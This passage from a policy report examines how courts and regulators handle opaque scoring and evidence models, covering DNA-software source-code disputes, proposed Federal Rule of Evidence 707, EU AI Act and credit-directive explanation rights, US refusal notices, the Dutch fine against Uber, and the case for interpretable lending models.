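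Loomis and the Houston teachers had similar complaints, but the courts applied different tests. The Wisconsin court found it enough that Loomis could check the model's inputs, while the Houston judge asked whether the teachers could check their scores. Part of the reason for the difference is that the Wisconsin court insisted that a judge, not the score, had determined the sentence.

The Houston test is close to the one proposed earlier for interpretable models, which is whether the recipient can redo the calculation with her own facts. Publishing the EVAAS software would not have let an individual teacher do this, because the calculation uses the results of pupils across many classrooms and she would have needed their records too.

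### Source code behind a DNA match

When prosecutors offer a model's output as evidence, the defendant's lawyers have both a motive and a right to attack it. The most developed disputes concern software for DNA mixtures, traces that contain DNA from several people. For such a trace, the software calculates a likelihood ratio:

LR = Pr(DNA results if the suspect contributed) / Pr(DNA results if he did not)

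A ratio of one million means that the results are a million times more probable if the suspect's DNA is in the mixture than if it is not. It does not mean that the odds of his guilt are a million to one. To calculate the ratio, the software has to make assumptions, for example about how many people contributed DNA and how often a small trace goes undetected.

DNA analysis programs can give different results for the same sample. In a New York murder prosecution, *People v. Hillary* (2016), the program STRmix linked the defendant to the DNA, but results from a competing program, TrueAllele, did not support that link. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the police laboratory had not validated the program under its own conditions.

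In *State v. Pickett* (2021), New Jersey prosecutors charged Corey Pickett with murder after a shooting in Jersey City, and relied on TrueAllele, a DNA analysis program, to connect him to DNA on a gun and a ski mask. They offered the court expert testimony and validation studies. Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code. TrueAllele's developer would let them inspect it only under conditions they considered unworkable, and the trial judge sided with the developer.

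The appeals court reversed that decision. It required the prosecution to provide the code and records of testing, reported bugs and changes to the program, under an order that kept the material confidential. The court did not consider validation studies enough on their own, partly because people who had examined the code of similar programs had found faults in them. Courts elsewhere have disagreed. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court refused access to the same program's code because the defense had not shown why it needed the code.

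Source code is useful for finding mistakes, but it explains little. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines, and reading them at ten lines an hour, the pace its developer assumed, would take 17,000 hours, or roughly eight and a half working years. In practice an expert would start with the bug reports and run test cases, so the accompanying records in the New Jersey order may matter as much as the code.

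An order like this also helps less with the black boxes discussed earlier. People wrote TrueAllele's rules, so a reader can find them in the code. A neural network may need only a few hundred lines of code, but its behavior depends on millions of weights, and an expert could receive all of them and still not understand them.

### The case for glass boxes

Brandon Garrett, a law professor, and Cynthia Rudin argue in *Interpretable Algorithmic Forensics* (2023) that courts should not have to settle for code and that prosecutors should use "glass box" tools, their name for interpretable models. They extend Rudin's argument about accuracy to criminal justice, where the data are often noisy and entered by hand. They think judges have tolerated black boxes in the mistaken belief that these are more accurate. Because a defendant's liberty is at stake, they would put a substantial burden on the government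 to justify any black box it uses.

Placing the burden on the government makes sense when interests conflict. The prosecution chooses the tool, or at least decides whether to rely on it, and is far better placed to commission an interpretable alternative than a defendant like Loomis, who could not have built a rival to COMPAS while in custody.

The strength of the accuracy argument depends on the tool. It is well supported for risk scores, since a three-rule list did about as well as COMPAS in Broward County. For DNA mixtures, the choice is mostly between secret and open software, and open-source programs such as EuroForMix already exist. Facial recognition is the hard case, because even the image networks that researchers call interpretable are readable only in their last step. A strict right to a fully interpretable model would keep face matches out of court. A more lenient right would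 admit them based on validation tests, but the defendant would again have to argue about error rates.

### Proposed Rule 707

A committee of judges, lawyers and scholars has tried to write such standards into the US Federal Rules of Evidence. Rule 702 already requires judges to screen expert witnesses for reliability. An expert who relies on a model has to defend that reliance, but a party might avoid this test by submitting the model's output without an expert, either directly or through a technician who ran the system but does not know how it works. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes the committee's attempt to close this gap with a new Rule 707.

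The committee voted eight to one for a first draft in May 2025, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. It published the draft for comment that August and rewrote it in May 2026.

| | Draft of 2025 | Revision of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would apply to a witness who gave it | The same, but only for products of artificial intelligence |
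| Standard | The four requirements of Rule 702 | The same four, written out in the rule |
| Expert needed to get the evidence admitted | No | Ordinarily yes, with other proof allowed in exceptional circumstances |
| Notice to the other side | No | Yes, in time for a fair chance to respond |

The evidence must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case.

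The first draft drew testimony at two hearings and more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). The American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the existing rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, objected in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the text would probably encourage unreliable evidence, since it seemed to invite parties to do without a human expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Her reply is convincing up to a point,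 because a rule that sets conditions on a practice is stricter than no rule, unless judges take the conditions as a sign of approval.

Defense lawyers were divided about timing. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers supported the effort but asked the committee to pause before adopting the text (NACDL, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties are already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Others questioned using Rule 702 as a model. One witness wanted standards written for machines, so that judges would not have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that fit an algorithm (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet*, 2026).

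### What the rule would demand of a black box

In its note to the revised rule, the committee says that if a party can't explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. But the party can overcome this with an expert who describes how the developers trained the system, together with evidence such as validation studies that show a low error rate.

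A prosecutor could therefore satisfy the rule with a well-tested black box, without explaining how it works. Garrett and Rudin want to prevent this unless the government can justify using the black box. The committee lists "lack of interpretability" among its concerns, but it expresses no preference for interpretable models and does not discuss post-hoc explanations.

A good argument for the committee's approach is that validation studies test the model's decisions directly, while a SHAP chart may look plausible even for a model that has learned nothing. But an error rate holds only for the conditions of the test. Suppose a face-matching program wrongly matches one innocent person in 1,000. If police use it to check a single suspect found through other evidence, a false match is unlikely. If they search a database of 100,000 people uninvolved in the crime, they should expect about 100 false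 matches, and the defendant may be one of them. The committee therefore asks judges to consider whether the developers validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case at hand, and whether its training data represent the population involved.

Several of the committee's other questions address the conflict of interest between the parties. Judges should ask whether organizations independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether the opposing side has access to it, such as through a research license. They should also ask whether anyone can reproduce the output, and whether the opposing side has learned as much about how the process works as a human expert would have to disclose. A defendant who got all this would be much better equipped than Loomis was, but the note only lists matters for judges to consider and creates no right to any of them.

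Once a judge admits a machine's output, the party offering it may not need to call anyone at trial to defend it. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that represents companies and their defense lawyers, asks in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* whether anyone can meaningfully test such evidence without an expert to cross-examine. Furman reports that the committee shares this concern. It suggests that judges tell juries not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. That instruction may not be enough, since Roth warns in *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* that judges and juries can miss errors and bias in algorithmic tools because the tools seem objective and work in secret.

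The rule also would not have helped most of the people in this section. The Federal Rules of Evidence do not bind state courts, where Loomis and Pickett faced charges. Even in federal court, they mostly do not apply to sentencing or bail hearings, where judges use risk scores.

### The rule on hold

On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to publish its revised draft for comment. It chose to consult technology experts and lawyers on the text first, partly to find out whether federal courts need the rule at all, and scheduled the conference with the experts for October 15. Federal courts still have no rule on AI evidence, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version of the proposal could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the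 project because of worries about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, has proposed another way to close the gap. He points out in his abstract that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit (Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*). If another person had told the officer the same thing, the judge would normally exclude the testimony as hearsay. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI and let the existing exceptions determine which of them a jury may hear.

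The committee had considered hearsay and set it aside because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine a machine. Bellin's proposal treats the impossibility of cross-examination as a reason to exclude the evidence. It would work well against a chatbot's opinion of who committed a crime. It may work less well for the models in this report, because an existing hearsay exception admits records that an organization keeps as a routine part of its business. A lender or laboratory that scores thousands of people a year could argue that its scores are such records. The judge could still exclude them if the other side showed that the method was untrustworthy, but the other side would need access to the method to show that.

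## What regulators require and can verify

Courts usually see a model only after someone has lost something and sued. Regulators can set conditions before a lender uses a model, and they can inspect it even when nobody has complained. Some of their rules entitle the person affected by a decision to an explanation, while others give a supervisor access to the model and related records.

### Explanations for the people affected

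The EU's AI Act classifies the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. Article 13 requires the supplier of a high-risk system to provide instructions and make the system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output. In lending, the user is the bank, so Article 13 gives a loan applicant no direct rights. Article 86 does give her a right to an explanation if a decision based on the system's output significantly affects her and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Bauer and colleagues describe Article 86 as the only rule in the Act that focuses on consumers.

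In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* amended the Act and postponed some of these duties. Under the amended *Article 113*, the part that contains Article 13 applies to credit scoring from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. According to the compliance guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the stated reason was that the technical standards and the bodies that certify systems were not ready.

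The amendment did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 86, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems were postponed. A lender could therefore argue that nobody can use the right until December 2027, and a court could reasonably decide either way.

The Consumer Credit Directive is more specific. EU countries have had to apply national laws based on its Article 18(8) since 20 November 2026. If a lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the customer can ask for a person at the lender to give her a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The directive's preamble says the explanation should also cover the main variables, and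 that she should be able to give her view and have the decision reviewed.

Article 18(8) applies whenever the assessment "involves" automated processing, so a lender can't avoid it by having staff weigh a score against other evidence. Such a lender may fall outside the GDPR's right to an explanation, a possibility the SCHUFA ruling left open. The directive also puts the duty on the lender, even if a credit bureau calculated the score. A bank that has never seen the bureau's calculation can explain it only if the bureau cooperates.

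In 2025 the Regional Court of Bayreuth in Germany ordered a credit bureau to disclose how it had weighted each item of data and what the score would have been without that item, according to Bauer and colleagues. The order comes close to requiring a particular explanation method, but the bureau can still choose what value replaces the missing item. The invented lender's applicant scored 6. Without her income, she would score −2 if the lender replaced it with zero, or 8 if it used the average income of 5. Removing items one at a time can also miss problems that overlap, as with the refusal reasons that Shanklin and colleagues examined.

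Bauer and colleagues point out that SHAP may also conflict with the GDPR's limits on reusing personal data for a new purpose, because it compares the applicant with other people, often past customers whose records trained the model. The Bayreuth court did not discuss this conflict, though it assumed in its order that the bureau may make such calculations. A lender with a published scorecard avoids the problem because it can explain a score without using anyone else's records.

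### American refusal notices

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The lender can't write only that she failed to reach the required score. According to the official commentary on the rule, the reasons must be factors that the lender scored, and a list of more than four is unlikely to help her. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. For example, it may write "length of residence" without saying that she has lived at her address too briefly.

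The commentary also allows more than one way of choosing reasons from a points system. A lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among all applicants, or with the average among those who only just pass. Suppose people who only just pass the invented lender's test average 5 for income, 1.5 for savings and 0.5 missed payments, for a score of 10.

| Factor | Points below all applicants | Points below applicants who just passed |
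|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 | 2 |
| Savings | 1 | 0.5 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 1.5 |

If the notice gives a single reason, the first method produces "missed payments" and the second "income". The regulator offers both methods as examples, so a lender can openly choose either. The table needs points for each factor, which a scorecard supplies. For a black box, the lender has to get them from an explanation method such as SHAP, whose settings it also chooses.

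In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the position that a lender can't excuse a vague notice by saying that its algorithm is too complicated to understand. In a footnote, it warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible with less interpretable models. In a second circular, in 2023, the bureau added that lenders can't just tick the nearest reason on its sample form if that isn't the real one. The circulars interpret the statute and Regulation B, which already require lenders to give applicants specific reasons, so a lender with a complex model has that duty with or without the circulars.

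An applicant refused because of a credit report also has the right, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, to get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. This right may be more useful to her, because she could discover that the report lists a debt that belongs to someone else.

None of these European or American rules requires an interpretable model. The 2022 circular came closest, since under it a lender could keep a black-box model only if it could validate the model's post-hoc explanations.

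### What supervisors can demand to see

Article 11 of the AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation on the systems' design, logic, parameters and performance, so supervisors don't have to rely on letters to customers. For credit scoring, this duty also starts in December 2027.

Bank supervisors began much earlier, in 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance known as SR 11-7 on the risk that a bank loses money because a model is wrong or because staff misuse it. Under the guidance, a bank should keep an inventory of its models and document each one well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it works and where it fails. People independent of the developers should challenge each model, and the bank should keep comparing the model's predictions with what happens.

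This kind of supervision gives regulators much more access to the model than any applicant has, but it mainly protects the bank. A bad loan appears in the accounts as a loss, but nobody learns whether a person who was refused would have repaid. A model could therefore turn away many reliable borrowers and still look good when the bank compares predictions with outcomes.

In Europe, large banks need the European Central Bank's permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. Under the central bank's 2025 guide to those models, any that use machine learning should be adequately explainable and perform well enough to justify their complexity. The performance condition resembles Rudin's weaker proposal, that anyone who introduces a black box should report how well interpretable methods did on the same task. However, it applies to capital calculations, and the comparison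 is shown to the supervisor, not to customers.

By contrast, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, in a 2025 paper on explainability for the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, suggest letting banks use models that are hard to explain if the models perform better and the bank has adequate safeguards. For capital calculations, they suggest that supervisors could limit such models to certain types of risk or apply an output floor. They also note that supervisors mostly wrote their guidance on model risk before advanced AI, and that explanation methods can be inaccurate and unstable.

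A capital floor limits the harm from a faulty model even if nobody understands the model. Suppose the standard method requires €100 million of capital and the floor is 72.5% of that, the level in the international Basel rules. A bank whose model calculates €50 million must still hold €72.5 million. A refused applicant has no equivalent protection, because she loses the whole loan and a safeguard on the bank's total capital does not restore any of it.

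### What the Dutch authority relied on against Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it detected suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated accounts whose ratings stayed low, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and passed to the Dutch authority because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands.

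CNIL, the French authority, cooperated in the investigation and gives the legal basis in *Automated decisions* (2026). The deactivations counted as automated decisions because of "the complete absence of human intervention", and they significantly affected drivers, who could not earn money on the platform while their accounts were blocked. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

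These findings are about Uber's procedure and what Uber told people. To reach them, the authority had to establish what happened after the software flagged a driver, but not how the software weighed one detour against another. Uber would have broken the same rule with an interpretable model. "Deactivate every driver whose rating falls below 4.5" is easy to understand, but if a computer carries it out without human involvement, the decision is still fully automated.

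Uber has appealed and disputes some of the facts. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivations and says it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Records of who reviewed those accounts, and when, could settle whether permanent deactivations were automated, but a SHAP chart of the rating software could not.

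The same records would be little help in judging whether a particular driver deserved to lose his account. Uber's systems flagged drivers who appeared to take unnecessary detours, among other things. A driver who went around a closed road needs the data on his trip and somebody who will listen to him. The Dutch authority argued in draft guidance from 2025 that reviewers must have real power to overrule the algorithm and must use it when warranted, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Many people may never ask for such a review. In a survey the authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they had a right to one.

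The case was also slow. The drivers complained in 2020, and six years later the fine is still under appeal. The requirement for a human decision has since weakened in Britain. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the law there has permitted most significant automated decisions since February 2026, subject to safeguards. The European Commission proposed a looser version of the EU rule in November 2025, and PPC Land notes that Uber's conduct would have been analysed differently under that text. Where the law permits fully automated decisions, a regulator can't establish a breach just by showing that no human reviewed them, so it has to examine the decisions themselves.

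### Ranking explanation methods against the AI Act

A bank that wants to keep its black box and comply with the AI Act has to choose an explanation method. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, scored ten of them. Lognoul, a lawyer, translated the Act's articles into properties that an explanation should have, in three categories: faithfulness to the model, robustness, and complexity. The researchers then rated each method from 1 to 5 on each property, and divided the ratings by 5. A method's score in a category is

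Σ (λ × rating) / Σ λ

where λ is 1 for a property that the law makes mandatory, 0.75 for one that is preferable and 0.5 for one that it partly requires. The total is the average of the categories that the article requires, which leaves out complexity for Articles 13 and 14. Methods that can't serve an article's purpose drop out beforehand. Anchors, for example, explain one case at a time, so they can't document a whole model for Article 11.

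For Article 86, SHAP got the top rating for faithfulness (1.0), 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for complexity, an average of 0.80. The table shows the highest-rated methods for each duty. RuleSHAP uses SHAP values to build a set of rules that imitates the black box.

| Duty | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 86, explaining a decision to the person affected | SHAP, 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 | RuleSHAP, 0.67 |
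| Articles 13 and 14, informing users and enabling human oversight | SHAP, 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 | Partial dependence plots, 0.65 |
| Article 11, documenting the system | SHAP, 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 | Partial dependence plots, 0.70 |

By the same formula, LIME scores 0.40 for Article 86, the lowest of the eligible methods.

The precision of these figures is misleading, because every rating is a judgment. ChatGPT produced the first estimates, and the researchers then changed all of them after reviewing the literature. Moving the legal weights (λ) up or down by as much as 0.2 did not change the order of the methods, but the researchers did not vary the ratings, which are weaker than the weights.

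SHAP got 4 out of 5 for resisting manipulation, but in the earlier experiments with deliberately discriminating models, it did not rank race or gender first in any of the German credit cases. It also got 5 out of 5 on both ratings for faithfulness, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that two very different models can produce identical shares. If its rating for resisting manipulation fell to 1, the same as LIME's, and both faithfulness ratings fell to 4, its total for Article 86 would drop to 0.67 and anchors would rank first.

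Sovrano and colleagues say that the scores indicate which methods look most promising but do not prove compliance. They left out interpretable models used directly for decisions, so their ranking can't show whether a bank would do better with one. An earlier legal analysis by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) concluded that different areas of European law demand different properties from an explanation, and that existing methods do not fully meet those demands, especially on correctness.

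### What an examiner can verify with each kind of access

A regulator's examiner might receive only a lender's explanations and decisions. She might also be able to run test cases through the model, or obtain the model and the data behind it. The Uber case also involved records of what people did with the output.

| Access | What she can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations and decisions | Whether explanations contradict each other or the decisions they should cover | Whether the lender chose them to hide something |
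| Queries | How the model treats any case she submits | Whether the lender uses the same model for real applicants |
| The model and its data | Whether an equally accurate model would treat people better | Whether the recorded facts are true |
| Records of the procedure | Whether a person reviewed the decision | Whether the decision was right |

Suppose one in a hundred of a lender's applicants is a woman whom its model refuses but would approve if she were recorded as a man. The refusal letters give true reasons, such as income and savings, and never mention sex. An examiner could read thousands of them without finding a contradiction. If she can query the model, she can take 300 real applications at random, change only the recorded sex, and resubmit them. She then has a 95% chance of seeing at least one decision change, and even one change is direct evidence that the model uses sex.

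That test would miss a model that deducts points for part-time work, even if it refused far more women as a result. To find this, she needs each group's approval rate, which requires knowing who belongs to which group. Lenders often lack such data, for example on ethnicity. Article 4a of the amended AI Act has made such tests somewhat easier since July 2026 by giving organizations a broader legal basis for using sensitive data to detect and correct bias, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

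A gap in approval rates does not settle the matter either, since the lender will reply that part-time workers default more often. To test that reply, the examiner needs the model's training data so that she can remove the item, retrain the model, and measure how much accuracy it loses. If it loses almost none, the lender's defense is weak.

A lender that knows it is under examination could answer the examiner's queries with a more compliant model than the one it uses on customers. The examiner can guard against this by choosing old applications from the archive herself and checking whether the model reproduces the lender's original decisions. If the model would decide 5% of the archived applications differently, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A cryptographic commitment, as in ExpProof, would strengthen the check.

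An interpretable model makes the most difference to people without an examiner's powers. Once the lender publishes its formula, an applicant can work out the result for as many cases as she likes on paper. She can also check the formula against her own refusal, which gives her one test of whether the lender uses it. The examiner needs somewhat fewer queries but still needs the archive and the applicants' data.

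### An independent intermediary

Few applicants will ever have an examiner working on their case, so Bauer and colleagues propose a trusted intermediary between lenders and the people they score. The lender would deposit its model, training data and documentation with the intermediary. A refused applicant could then request a plain-language report, which might combine SHAP shares with counterfactuals. In one of their examples, an applicant is refused because of low income and past late payments, but would probably have been approved with another $1,000 in savings. Supervisors would get a separate report on the whole model, covering its most influential features and its performance for different groups.

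The main attraction is that a neutral body, rather than the lender, would choose the explanation. Bauer and colleagues expect lenders to stress whatever the customer could change, such as her income, and to play down flaws in the model, which a neutral body has less reason to do.

The intermediary would also help resolve disputes about trade secrets. The CJEU leaves these disputes to authorities and courts, but many courts lack the technical knowledge to decide them. In Germany, people must also enforce their right to an explanation in the civil courts, where confidentiality orders bind outsiders but do not keep a document from the opposing party. As an expert body holding the model, the intermediary could decide what to release without handing over the model itself.

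If the intermediary were a public agency, it could have the legal power to demand models, but it might be slow and short of specialists. A private firm hired by lenders would depend financially on the companies it was supposed to check, as auditors do, and this could undermine its independence. Bauer and colleagues therefore suggest public oversight and rules that force lenders to change firms periodically. Under data protection law, a private firm that handles the training data on the lender's behalf must also follow the lender's instructions, so it could not check the lender independently. It could instead share legal responsibility for the data with the lender, but then both would face more obligations. A body that stored many banks' models and customer records would also be an obvious target for hackers.

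An honest intermediary would still use SHAP and counterfactuals, which is the objection most relevant to the earlier evidence. Neutrality prevents someone from deliberately choosing a misleading explanation, but the limits that Günther and colleagues proved apply even when the provider is honest.

Besides explaining the model, the intermediary could rerun an applicant's file after she corrects a mistake, or issue an explanation card with conditions that it had checked itself. It could also train other models on the same data and tell her whether their results for her differ. These services require the same access as the explanations and would give her evidence for contesting a refusal, though Bauer and colleagues mention few of them. The measures they suggest for judging a pilot program include user satisfaction and the rate of resolving contested decisions. The resolution rate is the better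 guide, because an explanation can easily raise people's trust without helping them spot a mistake.

### Requiring interpretable models for some uses

A regulator could avoid much of the work these procedures involve by requiring lenders to use models whose results applicants can calculate themselves. Nobody would have to trust an intermediary to pick a fair explanation, and a refused applicant could check within minutes whether a correction to her file would change the result. The regulator could limit the requirement to decisions that people often need to contest and that depend on a modest number of facts, such as decisions on ordinary consumer loans.

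Bauer and colleagues argue against this on economic grounds. A simple model may give the same score to borrowers with quite different risks, so the lender overcharges or refuses some of them. People with short credit histories, such as young adults and recent migrants, stand to lose most, because a complex model might find other signs that they will repay. They call it a paradox that the models best able to recognize that such borrowers are likely to repay are also the hardest to explain to them.

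Part of that benefit, though, comes from better data rather than complexity. A scorecard can give points for five years of rent paid on time, so a migrant with no credit history would gain from that record under either kind of model. Complexity helps when the signs matter only in combination, or when there are too many for a scorecard to include. A regulator could measure the two effects separately by giving the new data to both kinds of model and comparing their mistakes among people with short credit histories. If the scorecard did nearly as well, the objection would be much weaker.

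The requirement would also need a definition of "interpretable" that lenders could not stretch. Otherwise, a network whose last step is readable might qualify even if its reasons are as irrelevant as the car headlight that one network used to identify a seabird. Requiring that an applicant be able to calculate her own score from facts she can prove would exclude such networks. Many lenders would resist this test because it would also exclude scorecards that contain another company's secret fraud score.

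A softer rule would extend the European Central Bank's condition from capital models to lending decisions, so that a lender could use a black box if its performance justified the complexity. The regulator would then have to decide how much better the performance must be. If an additive model did as well as CatBoost did in the earlier comparison on credit data, the black box would make 14 fewer mistakes per thousand applicants, and the regulator would have to weigh that against the roughly 350 people who would be refused without being able to check why. Supervisors would also have to run the comparison themselves, or at least obtain the data, because a lender that prefers its black box has little reason to build a good interpretable model to compare it with.

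Disclosure rules already influence which models companies use. According to Bauer and colleagues, SCHUFA now relies only on logistic regression and boosted trees, because more sophisticated models might have to be disclosed in German civil courts. It gives consumers simplified explanations in an app and shows the full details only to data protection authorities. The legal pressure has made SCHUFA's models more conventional, but it hasn't given consumers a formula they can check. Logistic regression can be readable, but boosted trees are a black box.
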